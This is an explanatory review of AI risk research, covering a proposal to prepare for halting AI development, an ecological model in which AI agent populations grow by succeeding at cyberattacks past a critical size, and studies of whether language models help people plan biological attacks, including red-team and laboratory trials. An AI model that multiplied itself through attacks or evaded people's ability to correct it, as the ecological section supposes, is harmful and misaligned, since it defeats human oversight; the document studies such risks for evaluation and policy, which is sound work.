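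A government could also prepare to halt AI development without halting it now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the present course of AI development is unacceptably likely to lead to human extinction. It urges the United States to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements. The government would have to pay for monitoring and accept some intrusion into the industry, but it would keep most of the benefits that Vermeer wants to protect. His objection to an immediate halt therefore has little force against preparing for one. Preparing also strengthens the case for good warning signs, because a government with the power to halt AI would still have to decide when to use it.

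### Warning signs from ecology

*The Ecology of AI Risk*, a 2026 paper by Geist and colleagues in *npj Complexity*, takes a different approach to warning. It proposes assessing the risk from AI with indicators from theoretical ecology, the mathematical study of how populations and ecosystems change. The paper derives three indicators from population and ecosystem models, and discusses the limitations of the analysis and its uses in AI governance. Moon is the third of six authors.

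*Ecology of AI Agents*, a separate paper from October 2026, models groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in the way ecologists model animal populations. Ecologists often can't predict what each animal will do, so they write an equation for the total population and look for the point at which it switches between spreading and collapsing. In the paper's model, agents gain resources when attempts such as cyberattacks succeed, and use them to increase their numbers, while the environment's defences remove some agents.

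A simplified version shows how a threshold arises. Let *N* be the number of agents, *a* the number of new agents each one would add per day if all its attempts succeeded, *d* the share that defenders remove each day, and *p*(*N*) the probability of success. The population then changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *N*[*a* *p*(*N*) − *d*]

If the agents work alone, *p* is the same however many there are. The population grows if *p* is greater than *d*/*a* and shrinks if it is smaller, so the outcome depends on how capable each agent is. If they collaborate, larger groups succeed more often. Let *p*(*N*) = *N*/(*N* + *h*), where *h* is the number of agents at which half of all attempts succeed. If *a* is greater than *d*, there is now a critical population, *N*\* = *hd*/(*a* − *d*).

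With invented values of *a* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1 and *h* = 400, the critical population is 400 × 0.1 / 0.4, or 100 agents. A group of 90 would shrink because it would gain about 8.3 agents a day and lose 9. At 110, the group would gain about 11.9 a day and lose 11, so it would grow even though no individual agent had become more capable. If defenders doubled the share of agents they removed each day, the critical population would rise to about 267.

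Testing one agent at a time could miss the danger. *Ecology of AI Agents* recommends increasing the population gradually and testing along the way how the agents' abilities grow with their numbers. The gap between the current population and the estimated threshold could then serve as a warning.

In textbook ecology, an ecosystem close to a tipping point often recovers from small disturbances more slowly than a healthy one. Slowing recovery can therefore also serve as a warning when no one knows where the threshold is. If a disturbance fades at a rate of 0.5 a year, half of it is gone in about 1.4 years. At a rate of 0.05, that takes about 14 years. Someone studying AI might similarly measure how long operators take to restore normal service after an AI system misbehaves, and worry if the time keeps growing. The comparison is only suggestive, since some collapses happen without recovery slowing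 first, and recovery can slow for harmless reasons.

Methods like these face difficulties that ecologists seldom meet. It is harder to define one AI than one rabbit, because a single model can run as thousands of copies, which a company can start or stop in seconds. AI systems also change through new training rather than slow evolution, so past growth rates may be a poor guide to future ones. Defenders also respond to what they see, which changes the numbers in the equation.

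The ecological approach complements the scenarios in the extinction report. Scenario analysis involves checking whether each step of a specific route to extinction is feasible, so it can miss routes that nobody has imagined. Ecological indicators can give warning without a known route, because they track whether AI systems are multiplying or people are losing the ability to correct them. But a population of agents could pass its critical size and only send enormous amounts of spam. Judging whether it could kill everyone would still require working out what the agents could physically do.

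## Do language models make a biological attack easier?

The extinction report considers an AI that directs an attack itself. A more immediate worry is that a person will use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks, to help make a biological weapon. That person could kill a great many people without coming close to causing human extinction. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with other sources, such as the internet.

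Moon has no documented part in RAND's research on this question. The best-known study is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in January 2024. Its acknowledgments do not mention Moon, though they thank 27 unnamed RAND researchers who played attackers. Incomplete publication lists on the MaRDI portal and csauthors.net, with entries as late as February 2026, show nothing by him on biology. His documented work on biological risk is the pathogen scenario in the extinction report.

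### The 2024 red-team study

Mouton and colleagues used red teams, people who play the attacker to test how dangerous a tool or plan would be. Twelve three-person teams each planned a biological attack on behalf of a fictional group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had an LLM, a different model for each. Both models dated from summer 2023. The researchers assigned the teams at random and gave them seven weeks, with each member limited to 80 hours of work.

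Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone. They then met for two days, heard the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores for each plan, and scored again.

Each plan received a viability score, the geometric mean of its biological and operational feasibility scores. This gives lopsided plans a lower score than an ordinary average would, which is sensible because good logistics can't make up for biology that doesn't work. One team with an LLM scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability was √(1.25 × 4.50), or 2.37, while an ordinary average would have been 2.88. The difference is smaller for more balanced plans. An internet-only team in the same scenario scored 4.25 and 3.00, which gives a viability of 3.57 and an ordinary average of 3.63.

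| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with an LLM averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if the LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 64 percent of the time. The experts did not consider any of the plans workable.

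Judging by the chat logs and interviews, Model A seems to have helped so little because it refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. Model B answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. The result therefore partly reflects the safeguards of 2023, and the researchers did not test a model without safeguards.

### What twelve teams could show

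The study compared only four teams with eight, and scores varied a lot within each group. Based on the twelve scores in the table, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of an LLM runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. An LLM might therefore have raised a typical plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3, and the study could easily have failed to detect it.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 point, and that they would need ten times as many teams to confirm a difference as small as 0.22. On the published scores, they would need about sixteen times as many, because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size. They also write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", which is hard to reconcile with their headline finding that planning such an attack was beyond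 the LLMs of the time.

A team's make-up mattered more than whether it had an LLM. Three extra teams, all with an LLM, worked on the third scenario. Two of them had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew LLMs very well but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. Judging by its logs, this seems to have been due to diligent reading of published research rather than to the model. Scores among the six teams on this scenario therefore varied by about four points, while the average effect of an LLM was 0.22 points.

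With groups this small, one unusually good team can change the result. If the team that scored 5.24 had replaced the one that scored 3.57 in the internet-only group, that group's average would have risen by 0.42, nearly twice the measured effect of an LLM. The 5.24 was probably a little too high, though. Only four experts assessed that team's plan, and they skipped the discussion round that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

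An LLM might help novices most, but no team of novices worked without one. It is therefore impossible to tell what effect, if any, the LLM had on the two teams that knew little about biology or LLMs.

Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had overstated its conclusion. RAND had announced that LLMs do not increase the risk of a biological attack by terrorists or other non-state groups, but the teams in its study had only written plans. He also complained that RAND did not name the models, which makes its results harder to compare with those of other studies. Finally, he thought the scores left out useful information, because plans can fail for different reasons, and knowing those reasons could help governments decide which obstacles to strengthen.

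Walsh raised similar doubts about an OpenAI experiment, which concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The difference between people with and without the chatbot was not significant, but it would have been without a statistical correction that Walsh disputed. He gave RAND credit for using four scenarios, where OpenAI had used one, and for letting the teams choose their own approach.

### The argument over hands-on skill

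Brent and McKelvey (2025) reach a very different conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published in December 2025. They argue that models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated person through the development of a biological weapon. They think most safety assessments have missed this because of a mistaken belief that making a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which would mean that a chatbot that deals only in words couldn't supply what's needed. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by doing something and find hard to put into words.

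Brent and McKelvey reply that tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, many of which can be described. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who did complex chemical work for a bomb, learning largely from online sources. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult virology task and judged the models' guidance accurate.

The paper's title overstates what this evidence shows. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn hard laboratory work alone, but he did it years before chatbots like these existed, so it isn't evidence that an LLM would have helped. It is also a single success, and amateurs who tried and gave up leave fewer records. The conversations with the models are more relevant, but they tested the quality of the guidance, not whether a novice could follow it.

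Critics think the error is in the opposite direction. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, argues that assessments overrate knowledge that people can write down and underrate practical skill, the work of joining one stage of development to the next, and the need for a lasting organisation to carry out the whole process. The historical record fits that view. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or roughly 1 in 5,800, and the median death toll was zero. But almost all of those years came before LLMs, so the record shows how hard the task was without them.

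Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but that working out why an experiment has failed in an undocumented way takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is weaker protection than it seems. If that route would in fact require an attacker to solve new problems, the critics' case is much stronger.

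*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay on Brent and McKelvey's paper, asks whether AI lowers this barrier or just makes the parts that people can write down look easier than they are. Settling that will take more than arguments, and experiments with novices can help.

### Novices at the computer and in the laboratory

LLMs greatly help novices with biology problems that can be solved on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With LLMs, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without LLMs had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with LLMs beat them on three, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.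 The LLMs often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the LLMs could give.

Results in a real laboratory were much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the non-profit Active Site with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no methods. They also gave 77 randomly chosen participants LLMs without the usual safety filters, in addition to the internet.

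Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no LLMs (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant, and nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. The confidence interval for the LLM group's success rate relative to the internet group's runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times.

Partial progress gave the researchers more data. They tracked 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they combined the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that an LLM made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

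The two studies used different tasks and different measures of success, so they don't show that a fourfold gain on a computer shrinks to 1.4 in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

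In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the laboratory result before it was known. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the LLM group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent.

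The forecasters' median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, fell only slightly, from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which LLMs made novices five times as likely to succeed, they raised it to 0.7 percent. They evidently think a lack of laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles a would-be attacker faces in causing an outbreak.

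### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The novices may have failed because they lacked practical skill or because the LLMs gave them bad advice. This matters a lot for the future because better models can fix bad advice but can't do the lab work for novices.

In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the trial's chat logs and notebooks. (This is Christopher Rodriguez, not the Luisa Rodriguez who studied survivors of a catastrophe.) The paper concentrated on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing the practical work. In the LLM group, only 29 people tried an approach that could have worked and 12 succeeded, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41 percent. In the original records, 56 people appeared to have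 chosen correctly, which put the rate at 21 percent and made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and later used the wrong ones.

That higher figure probably overstates how well the whole group would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, Rodriguez and colleagues make a good case that wrong advice was a large part of the problem. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift.

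This makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to the models people use now. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results the following February, and developers have released several generations of models since the laboratory work ended. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says that studies this thorough often take too long to fit commercial release cycles.

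### Developers' own tests

AI companies run quicker trials before they release a model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Zhang and colleagues collect several of them. Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a 2024 trial with 30 experts. In trials of its later models, people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues say these later results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift trials were extremely small, some with only eight to ten participants.

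Such results can be hard to interpret. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory task. Ten used Beam, a new model, and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The developers concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

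That conclusion is too strong. Nobody worked with the internet alone, so the trial could show whether Beam was more helpful than Kimi but not whether either was better than a search engine. The median score of zero is also not very reassuring, because an attack needs only one capable person, and two Kimi users must have averaged 33 points to bring their group's mean to 6.6. A trial with ten people in each group will usually include at most two such people, and often none.

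Novices may not be the main danger. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone attackers gain information from AI but still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to use what they learn. States gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but even a modest improvement in a state's abilities could matter more. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The scientists did not necessarily want a weapon. The trials with novices can't measure how much a model adds to what a scientist already knows.

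### RAND's biosecurity work in 2026

RAND's researchers do not all agree on how dangerous AI has become. In August 2026 RAND published a report on preventing biological attacks that use AI, and its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She added that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast. Her assessment is much calmer than Brent and McKelvey's. It also contrasts with the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), published a month earlier, which says LLMs can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. Both could be right, since a model might give useful guidance that few people can carry out.

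Two other RAND papers from 2026 give some reason to expect the danger to grow. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer reveal anything about the newest models, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM agents can begin to operate specialised biology software, which could let people with less training use it. Neither study measured what a person could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

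The August report recommends nine measures to control access to dangerous information, make the necessary materials harder to get, detect misuse early, and deter attackers. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop RAND held in January, where 22 specialists devised ways to reduce the risk. The workshop laid some of the groundwork for the August report. Emily Lathrop, who co-wrote the extinction report, had also worked on the subject, co-writing *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025), which selects seven strategies to develop first.

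Limiting access to information is probably the most contentious of these ideas, because the data that could help an attacker also help scientists develop medicines. Guerra proposes tiers of access, with the most dangerous data open only to legitimate researchers. Axios reports that Anthropic already does something similar with its most capable model by withholding protein design and some other biology abilities from general users. But controls on an AI model do little against someone who uses a different model or none.

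Public health measures don't have that weakness. Shenk and colleagues report that the officials and specialists in RAND's pandemic exercises ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. Guerra also treats preparedness as a deterrent, since an attacker gains less if doctors can spot an outbreak quickly and contain it.
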